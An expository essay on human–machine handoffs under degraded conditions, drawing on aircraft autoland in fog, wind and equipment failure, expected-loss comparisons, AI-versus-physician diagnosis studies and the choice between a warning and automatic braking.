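# Which direction control should pass when operating conditions get worse

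## Two opposite designs for bad conditions

Many tasks now pass back and forth between people and machines. Autopilots fly most of an airline journey and pilots fly the rest, while railway equipment sets signals that drivers obey. Worsening conditions are a common reason for a handover, but some industries hand control to the person and others to the machine.

When fog hides the runway until the last seconds of an approach, an airline crew normally has to let the aircraft land itself. The pilots watch the instruments and can break off the landing. Railways do the reverse and pass control to people. When a signal fails, trains stop at it, and the signaller then gives their drivers spoken instructions to pass it. Both industries are mature and have strict safety rules, so it would be odd if either had the direction wrong.

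### What a handoff is

A *handoff* is a transfer of control over a task between a person and a machine, in either direction. The *giver* had control before the handoff, and the *receiver* has it afterwards. In the fog landing, the crew is the giver and the autopilot is the receiver. At the failed signal, the equipment is the giver, and the signaller and driver are the receivers. *Degraded conditions* are any change in the surroundings, sensors, equipment, people or available time that makes the task harder or riskier than normal, such as fog or a driver falling asleep.

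A *trigger* is the measurement or judgement that starts a handoff, such as a visibility reading or a driver's sense that the cruise control is following too closely. The *fallback* is the party or mode that takes over when the normal one becomes unreliable. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can wait without causing harm. A stopped train is usually in a safe state, but an airliner in flight is not, because it burns fuel and has to land.

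*Authority* is the right and the practical ability to decide what the system does, including to override the other party. One party can have authority while another has control. For example, a learner driver steers, but the instructor keeps authority by having a second brake pedal and the right to use it.

Researchers on automated driving have used this vocabulary loosely. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and traced the inconsistencies to 73 of them. Some researchers used "take-over" for what the driver does to regain control, some for the whole exchange, and some as a synonym for "handover". Maggi and colleagues also reserve "receiver" for the party that receives the *request*, which need not be the party that receives control. If a driver asks a car to give back the steering, the car receives the request and the driver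 receives the steering. Below, "receiver" always means the party that ends up in control.

### Who starts it, and who has control afterwards

People often confuse the question of who starts a handoff with the question of who has control afterward. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) combine these two questions in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* to get four types of handoff, and ordinary cars can illustrate all four.

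| | A person receives control | A machine receives control |
|---|---|---|
| **A person starts the handoff** | A driver switches cruise control off | A driver switches cruise control on |
| **A machine starts the handoff** | An automated car reaches the limit of what it can handle and signals the driver to take over | A car brakes by itself because the driver has not reacted to the vehicle ahead |

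Some traffic-jam assistants switch themselves off once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. Control then passes to a person who did not choose the moment and may not be looking at the road. A rule that people should take over in bad conditions therefore does not settle who decides that conditions are bad.

Lu and colleagues argue that a party that takes control has usually prepared to do so, whereas a party that has control pushed onto it may not have, so the giver needs to check that the receiver can cope. Their argument rests on the structure of the cases, not on measurements. The party that chooses when control passes can still pass it in the wrong direction. A driver can switch automation on in snow that the automation handles worse than the driver would, or take control from automation that was doing better, for example when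 following another car closely in a fast platoon.

Their framework also distinguishes handoffs that a driver merely prefers from those forced by a rule or a loss of ability. On a quiet motorway in clear weather, either party could drive, so the direction of the handoff hardly matters. Degraded conditions tend to force a handoff because one party cannot do the task or is not allowed to. Passing control in the wrong direction then gives it to the party less able to use it.

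An alternative to a handoff in bad conditions is *shared control*, in which both parties act on the same control at the same time. For example, a steering wheel can push gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver goes on steering. Lu and colleagues consider shared control a promising way to keep drivers involved when the automation drives imperfectly.

A *warning* leaves control where it was. So does a suggestion: if a car displays a message that cruise control is available and the driver turns it on, the driver has started the handoff. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked out what separates a warning from an intervention when a driver has failed to notice that the car ahead is braking hard. Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer correctly detects the danger and correctly detects that the driver is not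 braking. If errors in the two detections are independent, the chance of success is

P(detects danger) × P(detects no braking).

A warning needs both detections and also a driver who responds in time, so its chance of success is

P(detects danger) × P(detects no braking) × P(driver responds to the warning).

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two detections works 95 times in 100 and drivers respond to 80 warnings in 100. Automatic braking then prevents about 90 percent of these accidents, and the warning prevents about 72 percent. But automatic braking can do more harm when the computer detects a danger that isn't there, because braking hard on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision, while a false warning mainly reduces the driver's trust.

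The remaining alternative is a *stop*, which suspends the task so that nobody has to take it on in bad conditions. Some party still has to bring the system to a halt, and a safe state has to be within reach. Lu and colleagues mention a pre-programmed manoeuvre for when neither the driver nor the automation is steering or braking. It brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", typically a standstill.

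### From a fixed list to a changing division of work

Early researchers looked for a division of work between people and machines that would hold in general. The best-known attempt is in Fitts's *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report that ten psychologists wrote for the US Air Navigation Development Board. They judged people better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding fast and with smooth force, repeating routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once. This division became known as the Fitts list. The psychologists cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future, and machines now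 do much of the pattern recognition that the list reserved for people.

Two passages in the same report deal more directly with bad conditions, and they favour different designs. Fitts and his colleagues doubted that people could watch an automatic system for long stretches and then take over when it broke down, because a bored monitor loses track of the traffic. They wanted machines to monitor people and block dangerous mistakes. They noted that railways had long relied on people to keep traffic moving and mainly on automatic equipment to check for collisions. But they also suspected that people might cope with overload better than machines. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters where, according to informed opinion, human operators would have got at least some calls through. The psychologists admitted that their information was sketchy and called any general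 rule on this point "highly problematical".

Listing the strengths of people and automation does not determine who should decide when they disagree. By the late 1990s, the standard answer in aviation was that people stay in command. Inagaki and Sheridan quote this principle as "the human must have final authority over the automation", but argue that whether it is correct depends on the context. The principle remains influential. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) restates it for AI systems, with people keeping ultimate authority over ethical judgement and accountability as the systems become more autonomous.

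Other researchers dropped the assumption that each task should belong permanently to one party. In *adaptive automation*, the division of work changes with conditions. The engineer William Rouse wrote about this idea in 1988 as "adaptive aiding". The psychologist Mark Scerbo set out its theory in a 1996 chapter, which Inagaki and Sheridan cite for the distinction between strategies that a person initiates and those that a machine initiates.

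Between those two dates, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, examined for the US Navy how a combat aircraft might work this way. They described four kinds of trigger: a critical event, a measurement of the pilot's mental workload, a physiological reading, and a model that predicts the pilot's performance. The hope was that intermittent automation would keep workload manageable and pilots alert and in practice. They acknowledged that design guidance still rested mostly on "armchair" analysis, and that little research showed whether pilots could use such aids efficiently. They also reported a compromise on authority from the Pilot's Associate, a programme to build an intelligent cockpit assistant. The automation would need the pilot's consent to act, except where a failure to act would have immediate and dire consequences.

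In *adaptable* automation, a closely related design, the person chooses when to raise or lower the level of automation. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) notes a weakness in this design, which is that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate when they estimate their own performance and workload. This is a problem if operators change the level based on whether they feel overloaded.

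The problem now also arises with AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with limited human direction. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes adapting older transfer-of-control rules, which weigh the quality of a decision against delay and the effort of coordination. Such rules could govern when an agent acts, asks for information, seeks authorisation or returns control. Only returning control is a handoff, because an agent that asks, for example, which of two files to edit still has the task.

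### Why neither rule of thumb is general

Two rules of thumb recur in this history. One is to give the hard cases to a person. Designers automate what they can specify in advance, and a person is the obvious fallback for the rest because people are flexible. Fitts and his colleagues valued human operators for this flexibility when equipment failed suddenly or a unique problem arose.

The other design is "let the machine handle emergencies", which appeals because machines can respond faster. The 1951 report cites flight tests in which disoriented pilots, shown their instruments, took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft's attitude. An autopilot would have responded much sooner. Lu and colleagues recommend that a car act without the driver's consent only where the driver would otherwise get hurt, which is close to the exception in the Pilot's Associate.

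A situation can be hard and urgent at once. If a car at motorway speed is two seconds away from an object that its software cannot classify, the driver should take control under the rule "give the hard cases to a person", but the car should keep it under the rule "let the machine handle emergencies". Ranking the rules does not help much, because always putting urgency first would leave the machine in control even when its own broken sensors had caused the emergency, and always putting difficulty first would make pilots land by hand on a runway they cannot see.

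"Hard" also means little unless we specify for whom. Fog limits what a pilot can see but has little effect on the radio guidance that an autopilot follows. A signal failure disables the equipment, but the signaller can still speak and the driver can still see. The airline and the railway therefore look much less opposed, since each moves control away from whichever party, human or machine, the conditions have impaired.

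Passing control to the party that the conditions have spared is still too simple a rule, because that party may be unprepared or may still be the worse of the two. The right direction depends on what has degraded, whether the surroundings, the sensors, the equipment, the person or the time available, and on which party does the task better in that condition rather than on an ordinary day. It also depends on whether the system can stop safely and wait, and whether the receiver has the information, skill, attention and time to take control safely. Finally, it depends on who holds authority if the person and the machine are set to do different things.

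## What has got worse: autoland in fog, wind and equipment failure

Airline pilots may land an Airbus A320 by hand in a crosswind too strong for its autopilot, while the autopilot may land the same aircraft in fog too thick for its pilots. Control can therefore pass in either direction when the weather gets worse. During a landing, the radio guidance can also become unsteady, an autopilot can fail or a pilot can be exhausted, sometimes with only seconds left.

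### How an aircraft lands itself

*Autoland* is the autopilot function that lands an aircraft and steers it along the runway until it slows to taxi speed. Airbus's safety magazine, *Safety First* (2011), dates the first fully automatic landing of an airliner with passengers to 9 January 1969, on a French domestic flight into Paris-Orly.

An automatic landing normally relies on an *instrument landing system*, a set of ground transmitters that sends two radio beams up the approach path. The *localizer* beam marks the runway's centreline, and the *glide slope* beam marks the descent path, normally at three degrees. Receivers on the aircraft measure how far it is from the middle of each beam, and the autopilot steers to reduce both errors.

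*Preventing Runway Excursions* (Lutz and Venier, 2014) describes how an autopilot lands in a crosswind. On the way down, it keeps the wings level and points the nose partly into the wind, so the aircraft flies slightly sideways along the centreline. Near the ground, it measures height with a *radio altimeter*, which bounces a radio signal off the surface. At about 50 feet it begins the *flare*, raising the nose to slow the descent. At about 30 feet it turns the nose most of the way back towards the runway heading. Turning it all the way would require banking so steeply that part of the aircraft could touch the ground. During the *rollout* after touchdown, the autopilot follows the localizer along the runway while the aircraft slows.

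None of these steps requires a view of the runway, whereas a pilot landing by hand judges height and alignment mostly by eye in the last few hundred feet.

### Fog

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses runway visual range and decision height to define three categories of approach in its *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018). *Runway visual range* is the distance a pilot can see along the runway, as estimated by instruments beside it. *Decision height* is the height at which the crew must break off the landing unless they can see enough of the runway or its lights to continue. The metric equivalents below come from *LVO (Low Visibility Operations)* (Bernage, 2025), a presentation by an Airbus flight operations specialist.

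| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or more | 1,800 feet (550 m) or more |
| II | Below 200 feet, but at least 100 feet | At least 1,000 feet (300 m) |
| III | Below 100 feet, or none | Below 1,000 feet (300 m) |

These limits matter because they leave a pilot little time to react. An airliner approaching at 140 knots on a three-degree path covers about 236 feet and sinks about 12 feet every second. A pilot who first sees the runway at a height of 200 feet has roughly 16 seconds until touchdown and, with a visual range of 1,800 feet, can see 7.6 seconds ahead. At 100 feet, 8 seconds remain, and with a visual range of 1,000 feet the pilot can see 4.2 seconds ahead. With a visual range of 300 feet, the lowest in which the FAA authorises US airlines to land, the pilot can see only 1.3 seconds ahead. In the flight tests that Fitts cited, disoriented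 pilots took longer than that, on average, to begin a correction.

Control of the landing therefore moves to the machine in steps. In Category I, the crew can let the autopilot fly the approach, then disconnect it and land by hand. In Category II, the FAA normally expects the crew to use autoland, a head-up display (which projects guidance into the pilot's forward view), or an autopilot down to decision height. At the lowest Category II visual range, 1,000 feet, it accepts only autoland or a head-up display that guides the pilot to touchdown. Describing Airbus practice, Bernage lists manual landing as possible in the milder categories and autoland as mandatory in Category III.

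The FAA also distinguishes between seeing enough to check a landing and seeing enough to perform one. With a visual range of 600 feet, a pilot at a height of 50 feet can see whether the aircraft is positioned to touch down in the right part of the runway. The pilot can therefore supervise the autopilot and reject its landing, but cannot see far enough to take over and finish it by eye without guidance.

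The FAA does not require the crew to see anything before touchdown when they use the most capable autoland systems. It still requires at least 300 feet of visibility, because the automation does not steer the aircraft off the runway or taxi it, and the pilots have to do both by eye.

### Wind

Wind, unlike fog, pushes the aircraft off its path, and manufacturers have to show that autoland copes with this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's certification rule *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) requires an analysis that covers variations in wind speed, turbulence and beam quality and sets any limits on the system's use. Airbus' *Autoland Tests* describes flying a very large number of approaches to tune the autopilot, then completing the assessment in a simulator.

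IVAO's *Airbus 320 Limitations*, a reference page from a flight-simulation network, gives the crosswind limit for autoland as 20 knots for both the older A320 and the current A320neo. In a stronger crosswind, the autopilot can still fly a Category I approach, but a pilot has to land the aircraft. The A320 manual sets a higher limit for landing by hand, 33 knots gusting up to 38, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety organisation. In a crosswind of 25 knots with a clear view of the runway, control must therefore pass from the autopilot to the pilot.

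The two numbers measure different things. The autoland figure is a certified limitation, as Airbus' *Crosswind Landings* (2008) explains. The manual figure is a "maximum demonstrated crosswind", meaning wind that test pilots met and handled. Lutz and Venier note that it is not the limit of what the aircraft can do, though they advise airlines not to exceed it intentionally. In a safety bulletin, EASA (2014) reported a survey in which a significant percentage of pilots had no clear understanding of how manufacturers derive the figure. The gap between 20 and 38 knots therefore shows the winds in which autoland and pilots are permitted to land, not how much better a pilot is at, say, 22 knots.

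Airbus describes a crew who practised an automatic landing at New York's JFK airport in clear weather, with a crosswind of about 22 knots, just under the 23-knot autoland limit for their A340-500. They were also flying too fast, and something outside the aircraft had slightly disturbed the localizer beam. After touchdown the aircraft veered left. The pilots pushed the right rudder pedal fully and disconnected the autopilot, but the aircraft hit two runway edge lights. The damage was limited to scraped paint. Airbus advised pilots to take over decisively as soon as a landing starts to go wrong, and not to "assist" the autopilot by pushing on the rudder pedals.

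Giving control to a pilot does not guarantee safety either. On 1 March 2008 a Lufthansa A320 with 132 passengers approached Hamburg in a storm. The autopilot flew the first part of the descent, and the co-pilot took manual control at 940 feet, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The controller reported a wind of 33 knots, gusting to 47, from about 70 degrees to the right of the runway heading, which works out at a crosswind of about 31 knots, gusting to 44. That was too strong for autoland, and the gusts were well above the manual's 38 knots, the strongest crosswind Airbus had shown that a pilot could handle. The left wingtip struck the runway, and the crew climbed away. German investigators concluded that an earlier decision to go around would have been reasonable, the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

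Snow and standing water can also rule out both manual landing and automatic rollout. *Crosswind Landings* gives typical recommended maximum crosswinds for manual landings of 30 knots on a slightly slippery runway, 15 knots when braking is poor and 5 knots when braking is unreliable. According to IVAO, the A320's automatic rollout is approved only for dry and wet runways, so the crew cannot use it instead. If the crosswind is above the manual maximum, the crew needs a different runway or airport.

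### A disturbed radio beam

Autoland can be more exposed to distortion of the localizer beam in clear weather than in fog. Aircraft and vehicles near the transmitters can distort the beam, so controllers keep them away in low visibility. In good weather, controllers usually do not, because pilots can see the runway. Airbus therefore tells crews who practise autoland in clear weather to treat even a Category III runway as Category I. They must have the runway in sight by the Category I minimum and be ready to disconnect the autopilot.

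In one of the magazine's examples, from Singapore, at 300 feet the localizer signal became unreliable for about ten seconds. A red warning light came on at about 200 feet. The crew could already see the runway, so they disconnected the autopilot and landed by hand without trouble.

The crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 had far less time in November 2011. Their plane was landing automatically at Munich when a smaller jet, taking off further down the runway, briefly blocked the beam. The 777 was less than 50 feet above the ground, according to the aviation news site AVweb's *Autoland Runway Excursion Blamed On Pilots*, and it banked left and ran off the runway. The captain had not told air traffic control that he was using autoland, so they had no reason to hold the other jet back. AVweb reports that the German investigators recommended simulator training for localizer deviations.

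In both cases the autopilot's source of guidance had degraded, so control should have passed to the pilots, who could see. At 140 knots, pilots have about 16 seconds to take over at 200 feet and about four at 50 feet.

Such events appear to be rare. Airbus cites a European airline that recorded 725 automatic landings over three years, of which five were unsuccessful and none had significant consequences. The sample is small and comes from one airline, and Airbus published it in its own magazine. It supports the view that autoland is dependable within its limits, but offers little evidence about what happens outside them.

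### When an autopilot fails

Engineers design automatic landing systems to handle an autopilot failure in one of two ways. After a single failure, a *fail-passive* system stops controlling the aircraft without immediately disturbing its path or attitude, and a pilot must finish or abandon the landing. A *fail-operational* system can still complete the landing after a single failure, using the remaining automation.

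Bernage labels the fail-passive design "Back Up = Crew". Its minimum decision height is normally 50 feet, so that the pilots can check the aircraft's position before they commit to landing. If the system fails at any point before touchdown, the FAA requires a *missed approach*, in which the aircraft climbs away, but lets the pilot continue if that seems safer.

Fail-operational systems need spare automation. The FAA describes several acceptable arrangements. One has two autopilots, each with two channels that check each other. If one autopilot develops a fault, it disconnects and the other keeps flying. Another arrangement has three autopilots, so that if one fails, the remaining two can still compare their results.

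These systems use an *alert height* instead of a decision height. If a relevant failure occurs above the alert height, the crew must abandon the approach. Below it, the aircraft must be able to complete the landing after any single failure. Airlines may set the alert height at 200 feet or lower.

The FAA allows landings in lower visibility when an aircraft has backup automation, which can substitute for a pilot's view. The table gives the lowest runway visual range the FAA authorises at the touchdown zone and halfway along the runway.

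| Landing system | Rollout system | Touchdown zone | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either design | None | 600 feet | 600 feet |
| Fail-passive | Either design | 600 feet | 400 feet |
| Fail-operational | Fail-passive | 400 feet | 400 feet |
| Fail-operational | Fail-operational | 300 feet | 300 feet |

The 400-foot figure exists because the pilot has to steer if a fail-passive rollout system fails while the aircraft is still moving fast. If a fail-operational rollout system has a failure, the other half of the automation steers, so the pilot can manage with less than 400 feet.

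A fallback has to work in the conditions that made it necessary. When a pilot cannot see enough to finish a landing, the backup for finishing it has to be another machine. Abandoning the landing is easier, because a pilot can climb away on instruments without seeing the runway. A crew can therefore back up a fail-passive system in a visibility of 600 feet, even though they could not land unaided.

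The second machine also has to be free of the fault that stopped the first. In the Singapore incident, the flight recorder showed the localizer signals on both sides of the aircraft going wrong by similar amounts. Two autopilots that follow the same faulty signal will make the same error. The FAA therefore requires the assessment of a fail-operational system to include equipment outside the aircraft.

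### One approach, worked through

An illustrative aircraft has two autopilots, a fail-operational landing and rollout system, an alert height of 100 feet and the crosswind limits of the A320. It approaches at 140 knots in fog, with a runway visual range of 350 feet and a crosswind of 12 knots. The autopilots are flying, and the pilots will not see the runway until the last moment, if at all. They monitor the instruments and keep the authority to go around.

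Now suppose that the tower reports gusts of 26 knots across the runway when the aircraft is at 600 feet. That is too much wind for autoland. A pilot would be allowed to land by hand in that wind, but not in this fog, so the crew goes around and either waits for the wind to drop or flies to another airport. If the visual range had been 3,000 feet, the pilot would have taken control and landed by hand.

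Suppose instead that the wind stays at 12 knots and one autopilot fails at 400 feet. The other could probably land the aircraft, but a second failure would leave neither the automation nor the crew able to complete the landing, so the crew abandons the approach. The FAA does not intend crews to continue the same approach as a fail-passive one. They may set up a new fail-passive approach, but they would need a visual range of at least 600 feet.

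If the same autopilot fails at 60 feet, the remaining one flares the aircraft, lands it and steers the rollout while the pilots keep monitoring. The FAA does not require them to continue the landing, but the design lets them do so without intervening. On a fail-passive aircraft, the same failure would require them to take control and climb away, perhaps after briefly touching the runway.

A failure at 400 feet ends the landing and one at 60 feet does not, partly because the higher failure leaves more time for something else to go wrong, even though it also gives the crew more time to respond. The aircraft is about 32 seconds from touchdown at 400 feet and about five seconds from it at 60 feet. If the second autopilot is equally likely to fail in any given second, it is more than six times as likely to fail before touchdown from 400 feet. The other reason is that going around is easier from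 400 feet than from 60.

### Better information instead of a handoff

A head-up display lets trained pilots keep control in fog and land by hand, which seems to contradict the lesson about backups. It shows flight data and steering guidance on a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who can look through it at the runway. The FAA allows pilots using a fail-passive head-up display to make manual Category III landings with a decision height of 50 feet and a visual range as low as 600 feet.

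Bernage notes that Airbus, by contrast, does not use head-up displays for Category II or III landings. Its rule that Category III landings must use autoland therefore reflects its aircraft's equipment and procedures as well as the fog.

The head-up display gives the pilot some of the information that the autopilot would have used. The pilot still moves the controls, but follows guidance that a computer derives from the radio beam. If the display fails, the pilot cannot see far enough to land and has to go around. The display works well in fog, but it does not solve the problem of a disturbed localizer beam, which can mislead a pilot following the display much as it misleads an autopilot.

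A display can also serve as the backup. The FAA allows for *hybrid systems*, such as a fail-passive autoland system combined with a head-up display. The autopilot must be the primary means of landing, and the pilot can finish the landing by hand if it fails. If the combination is as safe as a conventional fail-operational system, the FAA may approve it for the same conditions. The lesson as first stated would rule out this design, because the backup is a person. But the pilot needs a second source of guidance, and the machine that supplies it does not also have to move the controls.

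### Five kinds of degradation

Finally, the pilots' ability to land can get worse even when the runway and aircraft are in perfect condition. Airbus suggests using autoland in good weather when the crew is tired after a long night flight, or when a low sun shines into their eyes along the runway. It also suggests autoland when one pilot is incapacitated, to relieve the other.

| What has degraded | Example during a landing | Where control should go |
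|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Thick fog | To the autopilot, or to a pilot with a head-up display |
| Surroundings | A 25-knot crosswind on an A320 | To the pilot, if the runway is in view |
| Sensors | Another aircraft blocks the localizer beam | To the pilot, who lands if the runway is in view and otherwise goes around |
| Machine | One of two autopilots fails | Below the alert height, to the remaining autopilot; above it, the crew abandons the landing |
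| Person | The pilots are exhausted | To the autopilot |
| Time | A fault appears at 50 feet instead of 300 | To a party that can act at once, such as a second autopilot already running |

Surroundings appear twice because worse weather can favor passing control in either direction, depending on whether it affects something the pilot needs, such as a view, or something the autopilot needs, such as wind within its tested range. Time differs from the other four because a shortage of it usually makes another problem worse. A shortage of time counts against handing control to any party that would first have to work out what is happening.

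Several conditions can get worse at once, some favouring automatic control and others manual control. An exhausted A320 crew has a good reason to use autoland, but a 25-knot crosswind exceeds the certified limit for it. The crew may do better to change the conditions than to choose between landing manually while exhausted and using autoland beyond its limit. *Crosswind Landings* recommends asking for a more favourable runway, and one aligned more closely with the wind might bring the crosswind back below 20 knots.

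## Which party does better as conditions worsen, and by how much

Exhausted pilots facing a 19-knot crosswind may land an A320 by hand or leave the landing to the autopilot, because the limits permit both. The safer choice depends on how often each would land badly in that wind and with that much fatigue, and on what could go wrong while control changes hands. The same quantities decide the direction of any handoff. Control should pass only if

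receiver's expected loss + cost of the transfer < giver's expected loss.

An *expected loss* is the sum of each bad outcome's probability multiplied by the harm it does. Both parties' losses have to describe the new conditions and cover the same period. The harm from the transfer itself includes the effects of any seconds in which nobody has full control and any mistakes the receiver makes while working out what is happening.

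### A worse machine can still be the better party

Suppose a machine's error rate on an ordinary day is 1% and a person's is 0.5%. Heavy rain then raises the machine's error rate to 5% and the person's to 20%.

| | Ordinary day | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate | 1% | 5% |
| Person's error rate | 0.5% | 20% |

If every error does the same harm and transfers take little effort, the person should have control on an ordinary day, and the machine should take over in rain. An alarm that tracks only the machine's error rate would instead call the person when it rains, because that rate is five times higher than in good weather. Over 1,000 rainy occasions, this would lead to 200 errors instead of 50, before counting any that the handoff causes. The alarm compares the machine in rain with the machine in good weather, but the decision depends on how the machine and the person compare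 in rain.

The answer can change if one party's errors do more harm than the other's. Suppose a machine error does five times as much damage as a human one, perhaps because people notice their own mistakes sooner. If a human error counts as 1, the expected loss per occasion in the rain is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 for the machine and 0.20 for the person. Control should then pass to the person, provided the transfer itself adds less than 0.05 to the expected loss.

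Duration matters too, because a better receiver reduces losses slightly every minute, while the handoff adds a fixed loss. If the receiver reduces losses by 0.01 a minute and a handoff adds 0.05, the bad conditions have to last more than five minutes to justify the handoff. They have to last more than ten if control must pass back afterwards and that handoff adds the same loss.

### When the same cause impairs both

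Landing in fog is an unusually clear case because the fog impairs only the pilots, whereas bad weather on a road often impairs both the car and the driver. *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) lists sun glare, rain and twilight among the conditions that can weaken an automated car's detection of obstacles. All three also make obstacles harder for a driver to see. If rain adds the same amount to the expected loss under either party's control, whichever did better before still does better, and a handoff would add the loss from the transfer itself without any benefit.

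A shared cause also makes each party less useful as a check on the other. Suppose a car and its driver each miss 5% of obstacles. If their misses are unrelated, an attentive driver would catch 95% of the car's misses, and both would miss only 0.25% of obstacles. If both miss the same obstacles because of low sun, the driver would catch none of the car's misses.

Overload can work the same way. An operator might look after 20 delivery robots, each of which needs two minutes of help once an hour, for a total of 40 minutes of work an hour. If a storm makes each robot need help three times an hour, the total rises to 120 minutes. Even if the operator is excellent at rescuing one robot, the expected loss after a handoff now depends on how many others are already waiting. A robot that would manage poorly by itself may still do better to continue or pull over than to join the queue.

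Two parties can fail differently under the same overload, as Fitts's example of telephone exchanges suggests. The party with the lower error rate under moderate load can be the worse choice under extreme load if it stops completely while the other only slows down.

### Do hard cases belong to people?

If hard cases should go to people, we would expect their advantage over machines to grow as cases get harder. Medical diagnosis is a good test because researchers can give doctors and an AI system the same cases. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports such a comparison for Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO.

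The system uses a language model to imitate a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth holds down costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

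Each simulated case opens with a few sentences about a patient. The doctor or the AI system asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model, the "gatekeeper", answers from the full case file. If the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one. Another model then scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the known answer, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

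| Case set | AI system correct | Physicians correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

On the very hard cases, the physicians could use textbooks and online references. Without these references, they scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The 14-point difference shows how much a receiver's error rate can depend on the information available.

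These results are strong evidence against the general belief. Based on these figures, if a clinic let the AI system diagnose routine cases but sent hard cases to a lone generalist, the error rate on the hard cases would rise from 17% to 64%.

These results do not show that the AI system's lead grows with difficulty, even though it was 47 points on the very hard cases and 33 on the emergency cases, because the two sets also differ in who wrote them, for what purpose and in what detail. The very hard cases are 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The emergency cases come from anonymised hospital records and read more like discharge summaries, according to the benchmark's own page, *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues. Any of these differences could have widened or narrowed the gap.

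The simulation also omits much of what a hospital would need to know before changing who diagnoses its patients. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues included no healthy patients among the hard cases, so they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Their 21 physicians were all generalists who worked alone and typed questions into a chat window. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that they were not specialists working together. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients, often to a specialist team, but the study did not measure such a team's error rate. It did not follow treatment or outcomes either. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

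*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study at the same hospital, avoided the problem of unlike case sets by using the same patients at every stage. OpenAI's model o1 and two experienced physicians diagnosed 79 real emergency cases from the information available at triage, after a doctor's first evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI model, and most of the time they said they could not tell. The table converts the reported percentages of correct or very close diagnoses into numbers of patients.

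| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 52 of 79 | 43 of 79 | 38 of 79 |
| After first evaluation | 55 of 79 | 48 of 79 | 40 of 79 |
| On admission | 63 of 79 | 60 of 79 | 54 of 79 |

With only the triage notes, o1 got 11 fewer patients right than it did on admission, while the physicians got 17 and 16 fewer. Its lead over the better physician grew from three patients to nine, so having less information impaired both parties but still favoured o1. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports similar figures from the later, published version of the study, 67% against 55%.

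A difference of nine patients is a weak basis for reorganising an emergency department, and both o1 and the physicians were giving second opinions from records. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions are often more about whom to treat first, where to send them and what to do at once than about diagnosis. A physician could make those decisions better than o1 even if o1 is better at diagnosis.

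### Warning the driver or braking for them

A machine may be able to do better than an inattentive driver, but it first has to detect that the driver needs help, and it will sometimes be wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan's comparison of automatic braking with a warning can show how serious those mistakes may be. In their notation, U is an unsafe situation, S a safe one and NA a driver taking no action. Quotation marks denote the computer's judgement, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer judges the situation unsafe when it is.

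If the computer's errors are independent, automatic braking prevents an accident with probability P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA). A warning prevents it with that probability times P(driver acts on the warning). With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, the probabilities are 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.941 for automatic braking and 0.941 × 0.7 = 0.658 for a warning.

The computer can also intervene when nothing is wrong. If it mistakes a safe situation for an unsafe one 2% of the time, then when the driver is not braking and has no need to, the probability of a false intervention is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA) = 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198. This probability is the same for both designs, because the same two judgements trigger the warning in one and the brakes in the other.

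Safe situations are far more common than unsafe ones. If one in 1,000 episodes in which the driver is not braking were unsafe, 100,000 such episodes would include 100 unsafe ones and 99,900 safe ones.

| In 100,000 episodes | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented | 66 | 94 |
| False interventions | 1,978 | 1,978 |

Automatic braking prevents about 28 more accidents, at the price of turning 1,978 false warnings into 1,978 false brakings. Let an accident cost 1, a false braking *b* and a false warning *w*. Automatic braking is the better design if

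28.2 > 1,978 × (*b* − *w*), or *b* − *w* < 0.0143.

If false warnings do no harm, a warning is a better design than automatic braking when a false braking does, on average, more than about one-seventieth of the harm of the accident that braking is meant to prevent. One rear-end collision as serious as that accident in every 70 false brakings would be enough.

That break-even point shifts as conditions get worse, and not always in the same direction:

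- If the unsafe share rises to one in 100, automatic braking remains better until a false braking does about one-seventh of the harm of an accident.
- If drivers respond to only 40% of warnings, perhaps because they are tired, the break-even point doubles to about one thirty-fifth.
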